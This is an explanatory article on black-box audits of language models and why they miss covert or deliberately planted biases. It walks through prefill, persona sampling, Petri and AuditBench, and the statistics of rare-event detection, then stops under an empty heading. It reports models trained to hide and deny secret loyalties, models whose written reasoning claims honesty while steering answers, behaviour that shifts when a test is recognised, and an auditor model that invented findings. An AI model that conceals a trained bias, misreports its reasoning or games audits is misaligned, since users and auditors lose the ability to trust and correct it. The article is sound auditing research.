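# Black-box audits of AI models and why they can miss a covert bias

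## What does a black-box audit of an AI model involve?

In a black-box audit, the auditor sends prompts to an AI model and judges it only on its answers, without looking at its internal workings or training data. AI companies, government institutes and independent researchers run these audits to look for problems ranging from simple errors to a tendency to deceive. One of the harder problems to find is a covert bias, which is a tendency, learned in training, to favour some party, brand, view or group. The model does not disclose this bias, and it shows only in some situations.

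In an invented example, a supermarket chain's website has a shopping assistant that runs on a language model. Someone who helped build the assistant has trained it to favour one soft drink, Marlo Cola. The assistant is fair when a customer asks it to compare colas, but when a customer asks what to serve to guests, it recommends Marlo Cola far more often than the drink's price or quality would justify. When asked whether it has a favourite, it denies having one. The circumstances in which a bias appears are called its activation condition, which in this case is planning for guests.

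### Where a model's behaviour comes from

Given a text, a language model computes the probability that each word or piece of a word in its vocabulary comes next. Software then draws one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero, the software always picks the most likely word. At higher settings, it sometimes picks less likely words, so the same question can produce a different answer each time. An assistant that recommends Marlo Cola in six answers out of ten will often recommend something else when asked only once.

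The probabilities depend on the model's weights, usually billions of numbers that stay fixed while the model is in use. As the model processes a text, it combines the weights with that text to compute other numbers, called activations, which differ from one text to the next. Training sets the weights. An algorithm runs the model on example text, compares its predictions with the actual next word, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction.

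Developers train a model first on an enormous body of general text and then on smaller, chosen sets of examples. The later rounds are called fine-tuning, and the model a developer starts from is called the base version of the fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning can change behaviour a great deal. It can turn a text predictor into a chat assistant, or a general assistant into a shopping assistant, and it can also add a preference for Marlo Cola. That preference consists of raised probabilities in certain contexts, which a great many weights produce together. The shopping assistant contains no readable instruction to favour Marlo Cola, so an auditor cannot simply look the preference up.

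A chat assistant is still a text predictor. It receives one long text in a fixed format, which begins with a system message containing the operator's instructions, followed by the user and assistant turns, each with a marker at its start. Ordinary customers can type only inside the user's turn, but several audit techniques consist of writing in other parts of the text.

### Four kinds of access

How much an auditor can learn depends first on the access the developer gives. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) took the distinction between black-, grey- and white-box access from software security and added a fourth category, outside-the-box access.

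| Access | What the auditor gets | What it would offer in the cola case |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The ability to send inputs and see outputs, and nothing else | Answers to any question about drinks |
| Grey-box | Black-box access plus some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible next words | The exact probability of "Marlo" at the point where the assistant names a drink |
| White-box | The weights and activations in full, with the ability to alter or retrain the model | A search for internal signals that respond to Marlo Cola or to parties |
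| Outside-the-box | Information about how the developer made the model and how people use it: training data, code, records, internal test results | The fine-tuning conversations themselves |

Outside-the-box access is independent of the other kinds of access. Someone may have all of the shopping assistant's weights without ever having seen its training data, or have the training data without being able to query the model. Grey-box access covers a wide range. Casper and colleagues place "de facto white-box access" at its far end, where auditors can run any analysis they like on the model but cannot copy its weights.

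An auditor's level of access tends to depend on their position. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) lists white-box access as typical for a company's internal teams, grey-box access for trusted third-party auditors, and something between the two for regulators. Outside researchers, civil society groups and ordinary users generally have black-box access.

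That makes black-box auditing the common denominator, but it also has advantages. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system being audited. The method works whatever the model's internal design, and auditors can ask an AI system the same question a thousand times, which they can't do with many other things they audit. Casper and colleagues think black-box access is not enough, though this is disputed.

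### From a suspicion to a number

An audit begins with a choice of property to test, and the audit can fail if that property is vague. Vadlamani and colleagues cite the case of COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that its false alarms were more common for Black defendants. The developer replied that the scores met a different standard of fairness, calibration across groups, which requires a given score to mean the same risk for every group. The two sides had not agreed on what would count as bias. For the shopping assistant, an auditor has to turn "biased towards Marlo Cola" into something countable, such as whether it recommends Marlo Cola to people planning for guests more often than its base version does on the same questions.

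The auditor then writes the prompts. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) fine-tuned openly available Qwen models to secretly favour one politician, then tested whether audits could detect it. A model deliberately given a known flaw to test detection methods is called a model organism. They wrote ten prompts by hand for each of five techniques, a common scale for such research. They also varied what the auditor knew in advance, from only the fact that models can have hidden objectives to the politician's name and the activation condition, and changed the wording of the prompts to match. An auditor with a tip about Marlo Cola can ask about that brand, but without the tip the auditor would have to try every product and every way of asking about it.

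Casper and colleagues warn that black-box results depend heavily on how evaluators design their inputs. Auditors cannot try every possible prompt, so they have to guess which ones are relevant. When they suspect a bias involving groups of people, they often use matched pairs, two inputs that are identical except for the attribute under test.

A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the auditor samples each prompt several times. Lamerton and Roger sampled three answers per prompt at a temperature of 0.8, which gave thirty answers for each combination of model, technique and level of prior knowledge.

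A person or a judge model then scores the answers. A judge model is a second language model that reads each answer and labels it according to written criteria. Counting how often the name "Marlo" appears doesn't require a judge, but noticing that the assistant dwells on Marlo's flavour and on its rivals' sugar content does. Judge models make mistakes, so careful auditors check their labels against human ones. Lamerton and Roger hand-labelled 50 conversations and found that their judge agreed on 45 and raised false alarms on the other five. For the thirty-answer tests, they therefore read every answer the judge had flagged and threw out the false positives.

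A raw score still means little without a control, which is a model that lacks the suspected bias and faces the same prompts. Lamerton and Roger used the Qwen models from before the loyalty training as controls. In their most leading tests, in which the auditor already knew both the politician and the activation condition, the smallest of these controls gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations because it was a weak model and the auditor was pushing it hard. Similarly, an ordinary assistant may often recommend Marlo Cola because the drink is popular.

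The last step is an error range. Lamerton and Roger used the Wilson interval, a standard formula for a proportion that behaves sensibly with small samples and with rates near zero. If a share $p$ of $n$ answers shows the bias, the interval runs between

$$\frac{p+\frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for the customary 95% confidence. Suppose the shopping assistant recommends Marlo Cola in 21 of 30 answers and its base version does so in 9 of 30. The observed rates are 70% and 30%. The intervals run from about 52% to 83% for the assistant and from about 17% to 48% for the base version. They do not overlap, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap, but the size of the bias remains quite uncertain. It is a little more uncertain than the formula suggests, in fact, because three answers to one prompt tend to resemble each other and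 the formula treats them as independent.

### Ways of asking

The simplest technique is to ask the model directly, for example by asking the shopping assistant whether it favours any brand of soft drink. An unbiased assistant would say that it has no favourite and recommends drinks based on the customer's budget and taste, but the biased one may well give exactly the same answer.

Asking a model directly about a bias can reveal it if the model's makers haven't trained it to hide the bias. Training that instils a habit can also leave a model able to describe that habit. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, and found that the models often readily admitted to the behaviour when asked. These admissions became much rarer after the researchers added a further round of training against them.

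An auditor can also test the model's behaviour directly instead of asking it to confess to a bias. For example, the auditor could ask several times what to serve twelve guests to drink on Saturday. An unbiased assistant would suggest a few drinks, perhaps ask about children or the budget, and name different brands on different tries. A biased one would keep recommending Marlo Cola. This test doesn't require the model's cooperation, but it works only if the auditor happens to meet the bias's activation condition. Asking for the cheapest cola for a packed lunch would not have revealed the bias.

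An auditor can do all this in an ordinary chat. Sheshadri and colleagues use "basic chat access" to mean the ability to set the system message, send user messages and continue a conversation over several turns. Their other black-box techniques need more control over the text that reaches the model.

In a prefill, the auditor writes the opening words of the model's answer, and the model must continue from them. For the question about favourites, the auditor might begin the assistant's reply with "The brand I steer customers towards is". A model trained not to admit its bias has mostly learned to start its answers with a denial. When the start is already written, the most likely continuation may be the true one, and the biased assistant may complete the sentence with "Marlo Cola". An honest assistant may say that it steers customers towards none, but it may also name a brand simply because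 that fits the grammar of the sentence, so a single completion proves little. Over thirty samples, the brands an honest model names should vary or follow the same popular names as the base version's, while those the biased model names should cluster on Marlo Cola.

Lamerton and Roger also tried putting the prefill in a scratchpad, a private space where the model plans its answer before giving it. The auditor would write the start of a plan there, "The customer is having guests, so I should mention", and let the model finish it.

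In another technique, which Sheshadri and colleagues call user persona sampling, the auditor ends the input with the marker that opens the user's turn, so that the model writes the user's next message instead of the assistant's. A model that learned to hide something as the assistant may not hide it when writing as somebody else. From an honest shopping assistant, the auditor would expect a range of customers who want nappies, ask about delivery times or complain about a bruised melon. The biased one might produce a surprising number of people planning birthday parties, because its fine-tuning conversations were full of them. These messages would not state the bias outright, but they would suggest where to look.

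This happened with one of the AuditBench behaviours, in which the models gave only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. An automated investigator limited to ordinary chat rarely discovered this. When the investigator could have the models write user turns, the models produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the models treated people from different AI laboratories, and identified the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. Lamerton and Roger's version of the technique lets the model write both sides of the conversation.

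Raw text completion drops the chat format, so there is no system message, user or assistant. The auditor supplies the beginning of a document and the model continues it. For the supermarket, the auditor might write "An internal review of the shopping assistant found that it tends to recommend". A model without the bias will write something plausible, such as "products that are out of stock". The biased model may write "Marlo Cola to customers who are expecting guests". If the model was trained against disclosure in chats, that training may have less effect on text that does not look like a chat. In AuditBench, once another model wrote varied openings, the technique did especially well on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions of it. This makes sense because a half-finished report resembles the text those models learned from.

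Prefills, user turns and raw completion all count as black-box techniques, since the auditor still only sends and reads text, but much black-box access doesn't support all three. A chat window on a website offers none of them, and an interface that accepts only complete user messages rules out user turns and raw completion. Prefilling is also becoming less widely available. According to Meridian Labs' *Running Audits*, part of the manual for the auditing tool Petri, many providers of leading models restrict it or do not allow it. Auditors who run an openly released model on their own machines, as Lamerton and Roger did with Qwen, can use every technique. An outside researcher auditing the supermarket's assistant through its website could only ask it questions.

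### Petri and other automated auditors

Ten handwritten prompts test only a small part of a model's behavior, and a bias may appear only after several turns of conversation, so auditors now use other language models for much of the work. The best-known tool for this is Petri, which Anthropic released as open-source software in October 2025. In January, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and measures to make the tests more realistic. Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, now develops the tool, which is at version 3.0. Anthropic handed it over so that the rest of the industry would see Petri's results as neutral.

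Petri uses three models, which Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* calls the auditor, the target and the judge. A person first writes a seed instruction, a short description in plain language of the situation to test. For the supermarket, it could tell the auditor to play a customer who is organising a party and find out whether the assistant pushes a particular soft drink. The auditor plans a scenario from this, writes a system message for the target, and invents any software tools the target can use, such as a stock database. The tools run no real code, so the auditor makes up their results. It then writes to the target as the customer, reads the answer and decides what to write next, for up to 30 turns by default.

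The auditor can also roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try another branch. The target has no record of the abandoned branch, but the auditor keeps all of it. Suppose the assistant has recommended Marlo Cola for a party of twelve. The auditor goes back and changes the request to a weekly shop for one person, leaving everything else the same. An unbiased target changes its recommendation only as far as price and quantity require. If the target is biased, it no longer recommends Marlo Cola, and the auditor has found the bias and much of the condition that activates it.

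When the conversation ends, the judge model reads every branch and scores it from 1 to 10 on a list of dimensions, citing the messages that support each score. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* lists more than 170 seeds and 38 dimensions that come with the tool. A default run still doesn't search for every bias. Sheshadri and colleagues, who used an earlier version, found that its built-in seeds focused on a fairly narrow set of situations, largely high-stakes opportunities for sabotage. Testing for a preference for a cola would probably require a dedicated seed and scoring dimension. Petri 3.0 works with a companion tool, Bloom, which generates tests for a single known behaviour to measure how often it occurs.

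Some of the scores concern the audit itself: whether the auditor set up a coherent scenario, whether the situation was believable, and whether the target showed signs of recognising a test. Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* advises users to check these scores first and then read the transcript, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently from one that does not. An add-on called Dish addresses this problem by running the audit with the real product's system message and surrounding software. The manual also recommends comparing two models' scores under the same criteria rather than trusting either score alone, for the same reason that experiments use a control.

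Anthropic has used Petri in its assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used it on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before that model's release. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes the tests, which simulated every action and checked whether the model would attack computer systems without permission. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists adversarial auditing as one of the company's methods, along with fixed tests and monitoring.

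An investigator agent is less constrained than Petri's auditor. It receives a model, a set of tools and the task of finding out what is wrong with the model, with no scenario to play. AuditBench used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, as its investigator. The agent questioned the target until it had written 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) itself, then made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. A separate model checked whether any of the ten was right, and the researchers repeated the procedure 16 times for each target and set of tools. Ten guesses is generous, and the agent knew there was a hidden behaviour to find, whereas an auditor of a real product doesn't know whether there is one or when to stop looking.

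Automated auditors can also report problems that don't exist. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) tried to make Claude Haiku 4.5 a better auditor by rewarding it for good investigations. When the reward depended on how alarming the findings looked, the model learned to make up alarming findings. Rosu and Wang got better results by having a judge compare two investigations of the same target and by including targets with nothing wrong with them, which they found necessary to keep false accusations rare. The best resulting auditor varied the framing and scenario between conversations and treated the answers as data, rather than pressing for confessions. An auditor of that kind would test the supermarket's assistant by changing the guests, the budget and the occasion in turn and noting when Marlo Cola appeared in the answers. It should report no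 problems when the assistant it is testing is honest.

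## When does a trained bias stay hidden from prompts?

The shopping assistant's trained preference for Marlo Cola is covert because the assistant does not disclose it and shows it only when a customer is expecting guests. In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) use two rates to measure how confined such a bias is. The preference rate is how often a model shows its bias when asked about the relevant topic. The leakage rate is how often the bias appears in answers on unrelated topics, where the base version would never bring it up.

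They applied the rates to one model with a preference for owls and another with a preference for the soft drink Fanta. For each model they asked 50 questions on the topic, such as what its favourite animal was, and 60 open-ended questions on other subjects, then counted the answers that contained the keyword. If $P$ and $L$ are the audited model's preference and leakage rates, and $P_0$ and $L_0$ are those of its base version, the bias is stealthy when

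$$P > P_0 \quad \text{and} \quad L \approx L_0$$

A covert bias fits this pattern, and the model also keeps quiet about it.

### What a covert bias is not

A bias is covert if it is not disclosed. If the supermarket's website stated that Marlo's maker pays for recommendations, customers could discount the advice. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) notes that regulation, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with a loyalty that a developer has documented. They are much less effective against one that nobody knows about.

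A fixed-trigger backdoor ties one input to one output. Lamerton and Roger built one to compare with their loyal models. An odd sentence about a sunset made the model output a declaration of love for a politician. In contrast, any request that involves guests triggers the cola bias, and the wording of the assistant's recommendation varies each time.

A secret loyalty is a covert bias that someone installed on purpose to serve a specific actor, called the principal. The assistant has a secret loyalty if Marlo's maker bribed an engineer to train the preference into it. If the preference came from the training data by accident, it is only a covert bias, although customers get the same advice in both cases.

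A model is sandbagging when it deliberately does worse on a test than it could, for instance by failing chemistry questions it can answer. An auditor who suspects this tries to get higher scores out of the model. Higher scores would show what the model is able to do, but not whether it has a bias, such as a preference for one cola.

Secret loyalties also vary a good deal. Kwon and colleagues place them on two dimensions, which the research organisation Forethought sets out in *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*. Activation breadth describes when the model acts on its loyalty, from only when it meets a narrow trigger chosen by the attacker to whenever it judges the context suitable. Action-space breadth describes what the model does, from a single action fixed in advance to whatever actions it judges useful. An assistant that was narrow on both dimensions would name Marlo Cola whenever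 a customer typed a certain phrase. One that was broad on both would look for chances to promote Marlo Cola in every conversation, and might recommend salty snacks, say a rival drink was out of stock or put Marlo Cola in the basket unasked.

A loyalty that activates in more contexts gives an auditor more chances to see it, but it is harder to recognise if the model can act on it in many ways. A judge model told to look for recommendations of Marlo Cola would miss recommendations of salty snacks. According to the essay *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, checking a suspected backdoor takes one run with the trigger, while checking a loyalty takes tests across many contexts. A model that decides for itself when to act could also consider the risk of detection.

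### The bias appears only in a narrow situation

Fine-tuning can raise the probability of "Marlo" in contexts that involve guests and leave it almost unchanged everywhere else. Even questions on the right topic may then miss the bias. Suppose an auditor asks a wide assortment of questions about cola, and one in twenty mentions guests. The assistant recommends Marlo Cola in 70% of its answers to those and in 30% of the rest, which is also the base version's rate. Its overall rate is

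$$0.05 \times 0.70 + 0.95 \times 0.30 = 0.32$$

An audit of ordinary size would never notice a difference between 32% and 30%. On the guest questions alone the difference is 40 points.

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, found a bias of this kind in a commercial model. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 for the probability that the "AI bubble" would pop within five years, in prompts that said the user was considering investing in an AI company. The model gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, its maker, than when it was OpenAI. An auditor who asked the same question without naming a company would have seen an ordinary forecast.

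To find such a bias, an auditor needs to know the situations in which people use the product. From the supermarket's customer logs, the auditor would learn that many people mention guests, a budget or a child's birthday, and would know to vary those features in the prompts.

### The auditor does not know the topic or the beneficiary

Someone who plants a bias knows its topic and can check that the model appears unbiased on everything else, while an auditor has to search for the topic. Standard bias tests cover categories such as gender and race, and none covers owls or soft drinks. In Lamerton and Roger's handwritten tests, even auditors who knew the activation condition found nothing until they also knew the politician's name.

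Talaei and colleagues go further and claim that no method can reliably find a stealthy bias without knowledge of the topic. In their own tests, however, the automated auditor Petri identified the owl preference in 37% of its sessions on the stealthy model and the Fanta preference in 33% without being told the topic. Its instructions and scoring were written specially for hidden preferences, though, and a favourite animal is one of the first things an auditor with such instructions might ask about. Running more sessions until one succeeds is a limited remedy, because Talaei and colleagues consider it unreliable to count any single positive session as a detection when the auditor does not know the topic.

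A list of suspects helps more. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that only a limited number of actors could plausibly want a model's loyalty and be able to get it. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* estimates that there are about 25 high-priority principals, mainly senior officials and the heads of AI companies, or 500 to 2,000 if all the technical insiders at leading laboratories are included. Auditors could test for each by name, though each name would take many conversations. These lists suit loyalties that might help somebody seize power. They would not include a soft-drink maker, so an auditor working for the supermarket would do better with a list of the supermarket's suppliers.

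### The model does not report the bias

A model predicts text about itself the same way it predicts any other text, so it can be trained to deny a bias, as some of the AuditBench models were. Betley and colleagues found that models also make misleading statements about biases that nobody is known to have planted.

In the main experiment, models estimated odd quantities, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet with a friend. In one version of the prompt, an estimate above a threshold would send money to a good cause and an estimate below it to a bad one. The other version swapped the causes. The threshold was the model's own median estimate when the prompt contained no bet, so if a model ignored the bet, its estimates would favor the good cause half the time. Estimates from Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro favored the good cause about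 90% of the time, and those from GPT-5.6 favored it 58% of the time.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. The Claude models often kept revising their estimate until it landed on the good side, while writing that they were being honest and ignoring the bet. Qwen3.6 often wrote openly that it was aiming for the good cause. The same question therefore brought out a covert bias in the Claude models and an open one in Qwen3.6, and an auditor who believed the written reasoning would have wrongly cleared the Claude models.

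Betley and colleagues detected the bias with matched pairs of prompts, without relying on the models' statements about it. The supermarket's auditor can do the same with guests and disregard the assistant's denial.

### The rest of its behaviour matches the base version

An auditor who has the base version can run both models on ordinary conversations and look for differences. A common measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the base version gives the next word $v$ the probability $P(v)$ and the audited model gives it $Q(v)$, the divergence is

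$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{v}P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

KL divergence measures how much two models' word predictions differ, and it is zero when they agree exactly. Lamerton and Roger averaged it over the words of ordinary chats and got values between 0.002 and 0.004 for their three main loyal models. Turning an even choice between two words into a 55–45 choice gives 0.005. The averages are small because ordinary chats almost never meet the loyalty's activation condition, so even a large change in the rare chats that do meet it has little effect.

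An auditor who knew the suspect topic could find the difference by comparing the two models on it. Otherwise, the auditor could use grey-box access to the models' word probabilities. Talaei and colleagues argue that training cannot confine its effects perfectly, so a biased model assigns slightly different word probabilities from its base version on every prompt, including unrelated ones. Those differences are too small to show up in the text the model writes.

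### Honest models sometimes give similar answers

The base version recommends Marlo Cola to people with guests in 9 answers out of 30, and the shopping assistant in 21. Betley and colleagues use a simple formula to estimate how many answers a bias has decided. It assumes that the bias, when it operates, always produces the favoured answer, and that otherwise the model answers as it would without the bias. If $p_1$ is the share of favoured answers with the suspected influence present and $p_0$ is the share without it, then

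$$p_{\text{biased}}=\frac{p_1-p_0}{1-p_0}$$

For the assistant this gives $(0.7-0.3)/(1-0.3)$, or 57%. The bias decided about 17 of the 30 answers, and about 4 more would have named Marlo Cola anyway. Nothing in the 21 answers shows which 4 those are, so neither a customer nor an auditor can show that the bias decided any particular one.

A model may also make a false confession, going along with an auditor who keeps asking whom it secretly serves. Lamerton and Roger warned their judge model about this and told it to accept a confession only if it named the right politician, activation condition and behaviour. Even so, when they read the 106 answers it flagged in the handwritten tests, they confirmed only 71. Someone auditing a real product doesn't know the correct answers and can easily mistake an invented loyalty for a real one.

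An auditor can address this with closely matched controls. Besides running the base version, the auditor can put a different beneficiary into the same prompts. Lamerton and Roger did this with four other politicians, who drew loyal-looking answers less often than the real principal did. If leading questions about a rival cola produce just as many confessions, the confessions about Marlo Cola are not evidence of a trained bias.

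### The model recognises a test

Models are fairly good at telling tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) gave 12 models prompts from 13 benchmarks and from real use, and asked which were which. It reports scores above 0.75, where the score is the chance that a model rates a random test prompt as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked inside six open models instead. A simple classifier that read the models' activations separated test prompts from real ones with a score above 0.7 in every model.

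A model can recognise a test without behaving differently in it. For bias, the most telling comparison is in *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026), which had 14 models divide $10,000 among people appealing for help with rent, medical bills or education. The applicants' names signalled race and gender. In the transparent version, the appeals in a prompt were identical except for the names. In the disguised version, each appeal also described a different hardship, and Lukk rotated the names so that each group appeared with each hardship equally often. No single disguised prompt looked like an audit, but the whole set still revealed any effect of the names.

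| | Transparent | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with an equal split, race (median model) | 100% | 2% |
| Prompts with an equal split, gender (median model) | 100% | 28% |
| Average gap between racial groups | $36 | $121 |
| Average gap between men and women | $25 | $102 |

The fall in equal splits proves little by itself, because different hardships can justify different amounts. The larger gaps between groups are better evidence, but some of that growth may be noise. Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap regardless of its direction, and random variation tends to raise such an average. The gaps are also small compared with the effect of the stories. People whose need had an outside cause received $469 more than people who had brought it on themselves.

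Lukk offers three explanations for the equal splits. The models may recognise an audit, they may be reacting to the prompts' resemblance to bias tests in their training data, or they may be right to treat people equally when only the names differ. He responds to the third explanation that the same principle should hold when the comparison is less obvious. He concludes that, under any of the three, the transparent test understates the disparities the same models produce in more realistic conditions.

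Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, found a similar shift in six open models. They asked which pronoun the models linked with physical traits such as long hair, and varied whether the prompt mentioned gender and whether it was worded as a test question. The more test-like prompts produced more "they" and less "he". However, mentioning gender changes the question as well as the setting. Gao and Kreiss also do not claim that the models have a separate internal state for tests.

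Betley and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by adding a note to the giraffe question and the others in its set, saying that the prompt was an evaluation. On average, the note reduced the bias. The bias can fall even if the model never mentions a test, so an auditor cannot rule out this effect by searching the answers for the word "evaluation". A planted bias can also be designed to depend on such cues. Lamerton and Roger described an activation condition that included evidence that the situation was real and not a researcher's probe.

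Auditors can reduce the effect by using prompts from real conversations, or by spreading the comparison across many varied prompts, as Lukk did. A test of the shopping assistant could use a hundred ordinary grocery requests, half of which happen to mention guests.

### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's posts

In July 2025, outsiders found an undisclosed influence on Grok 4, a leading commercial chatbot, within days of its release. The chatbot, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, could search the web and Musk's social network X. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, describes paying $22.50 for a month's access and asking for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the Israel–Palestine conflict. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject before answering "Israel". The product displayed its searches and a trace of its reasoning, so any user could see the influence.

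Without that display, Willison would have seen only a one-word answer that many people and models might give. Another user who asked the same question saw Grok search for its own earlier statements and answer "Palestine". Asking Grok about Musk's influence would not have helped much either. eNCA's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* reports that AFP reporters saw Grok consult Musk's posts, but most of its answers did not cite him. When they asked whether its programming included instructions to consult his opinions, Grok answered that it did not.

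The activation condition was also easy to meet, since users often ask chatbots about politics. Grok looked up Musk's views when asked about abortion and immigration. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) notes that it did not do so when someone asked for the best type of mango. Musk, as the company's owner, was the obvious person to suspect. The wording still mattered, because Willison got a long comparison of both sides when he asked whom "one" should support instead of whom Grok supported.

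Grok readily repeated its system message, which contained no instruction to consult Musk. Willison guessed that the model had inferred on its own that its owner's views were relevant. Four days later xAI gave much the same explanation. The company said that Grok, when asked for its opinion, reasoned that an AI has none and looked for the opinions of xAI or Musk to match the company. xAI changed the system message to require independent analysis. The Decoder also found a note in an earlier revision of the message promising a fix to the model itself.

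### Biases that nobody planted

If xAI's account is right, nobody designed Grok's habit. The shopping assistant could also have acquired its preference by accident. Perhaps its fine-tuning conversations date from a summer when Marlo Cola was on special offer, so most of the party hosts in them bought it. Talaei and colleagues list both ordinary training and data tampering by a supplier among the possible sources of a stealthy bias.

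Another of Betley and colleagues' tests shows how subtle an apparently accidental bias can be. A user with an interesting job had been offered a duller one with better pay, and asked only for research papers on how much interesting work matters. One relevant paper argues that employees can reshape a dull job into a more meaningful one. Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, and in 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. However, it mentioned a possible conflict of interest in about half of its answers about an Anthropic offer, while most of the other models almost never mentioned a possible bias.

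Developers may find such a bias hard to train away because reinforcement learning, a common method for the later stages of training, scores answers individually. Each of these reading lists is reasonable on its own, and the bias appears only when someone compares many of them.

An accidental bias also weakens two of the auditor's remedies. A list of suspects may not include anyone who benefits from it. And if the bias arose early in training, the base version may share it, so comparing the two models would show no difference. Betley and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each model with itself, changing only the company's name. That method shows whom a model favours, but an auditor would need the developer's records to learn whether anyone intended the bias.

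## How many prompts would it take to find a rare bias?

Some biases are unmistakable once they appear. Lamerton and Roger's loyal models encouraged users to commit political violence on behalf of one politician, and a single answer like that from a commercial chatbot would be enough to start an investigation. An auditor needs to see such a bias only once, so the number of prompts needed to find it depends on how often it appears.

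### The chance of seeing it at least once

Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of the auditor's prompts that bring the bias out. One prompt fails to do so with probability $1-\varepsilon$. If the prompts are independent of each other, $m$ of them all fail with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$P(\text{found})=1-(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

Let $\eta$ be the risk of missing the bias that the auditor will accept. Because $(1-\varepsilon)^m$ is never larger than $e^{-\varepsilon m}$, the risk is no greater than $\eta$ once

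$$m \ge \frac{\ln(1/\eta)}{\varepsilon}$$

For a 95% chance of finding the bias, $\eta$ is 0.05 and $\ln(1/\eta)$ is almost exactly 3, so the auditor needs about $3/\varepsilon$ prompts.

| Prompts that bring out the bias | Prompts needed for a 95% chance | Chance of success with 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 60 | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 9.5% |
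| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 0.1% |

If a bias appears in one of every 10,000 answers, an audit of 1,000 prompts will miss it about nine times out of ten. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that test sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of prompts, while models in use answer billions a day. In a billion answers, the same bias would appear about 100,000 times, so it can still reach many people.

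The share $\varepsilon$ is the product of three numbers. If one prompt in 4,000 meets the activation condition, the model shows the bias in half of its answers to those prompts, and the judge model detects it 80% of the time, then $\varepsilon$ is one in 10,000. Resampling the same prompt can help if the prompt meets the condition but the model shows the bias only occasionally, though it won't help if none of the auditor's prompts meets the condition.

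Testers can also use shortcuts to measure rare answers, but these don't help them find rare prompts. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, for which plain sampling is impractical. Its method breaks the rare event into a chain of more common steps and multiplies their probabilities. For example, nine steps that each happen one time in ten make up a one-in-a-billion event, and a tester can measure each step with a modest number of samples. However, the tester has to know which output to look for.

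False alarms are a problem too. In an audit of 30,000 prompts, about three answers would show the one-in-10,000 bias, while a judge model that wrongly flags 1% of honest answers would flag about 300 of those. The auditor could tell the two groups apart by sending each flagged prompt many more times to both the audited model and its base version.

### What a clean result rules out

By the same formula, 30 independent trials produce no hits with probability $(1-p)^{30}$ if the true rate is $p$. This probability falls to 5% when $p$ is about 9.5%. (The match with the 9.5% in the table is a coincidence.) An auditor who sees no hits in 30 trials can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about one in ten.

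Lamerton and Roger's 30 answers per test were not fully independent, since they came from only ten prompts. If the three answers to each prompt always agreed, the test would in effect have only ten trials, and finding no biased answers would not rule out a rate of up to 26%.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that finding an input that causes a failure does not show how often the failure happens. An auditor might find a prompt about guests that produces Marlo Cola ten times out of ten and still not know how many customers have guests.

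Jones and colleagues use a small test to forecast a model's worst case among many more prompts. For each test prompt, they estimate the probability that the model will misbehave, even if it has not done so yet. They then extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities. After they transform the probabilities, the highest value expected among $n$ prompts rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of $n$, so they can extend the line to much larger numbers of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst case among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse, such as requests for dangerous chemistry, came within a factor of ten of the true value.

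This impressive result depends on the test prompts coming from the same distribution as the real ones, and on the risk rising smoothly from ordinary prompts to the worst. The risk from the cola bias may not rise smoothly. If none of the 900 prompts mentions guests, the auditor is extrapolating from prompts on which the bias has no effect. The version of the method that takes less compute also requires the model's word probabilities, so the auditor needs grey-box access.

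### When the bias is faint

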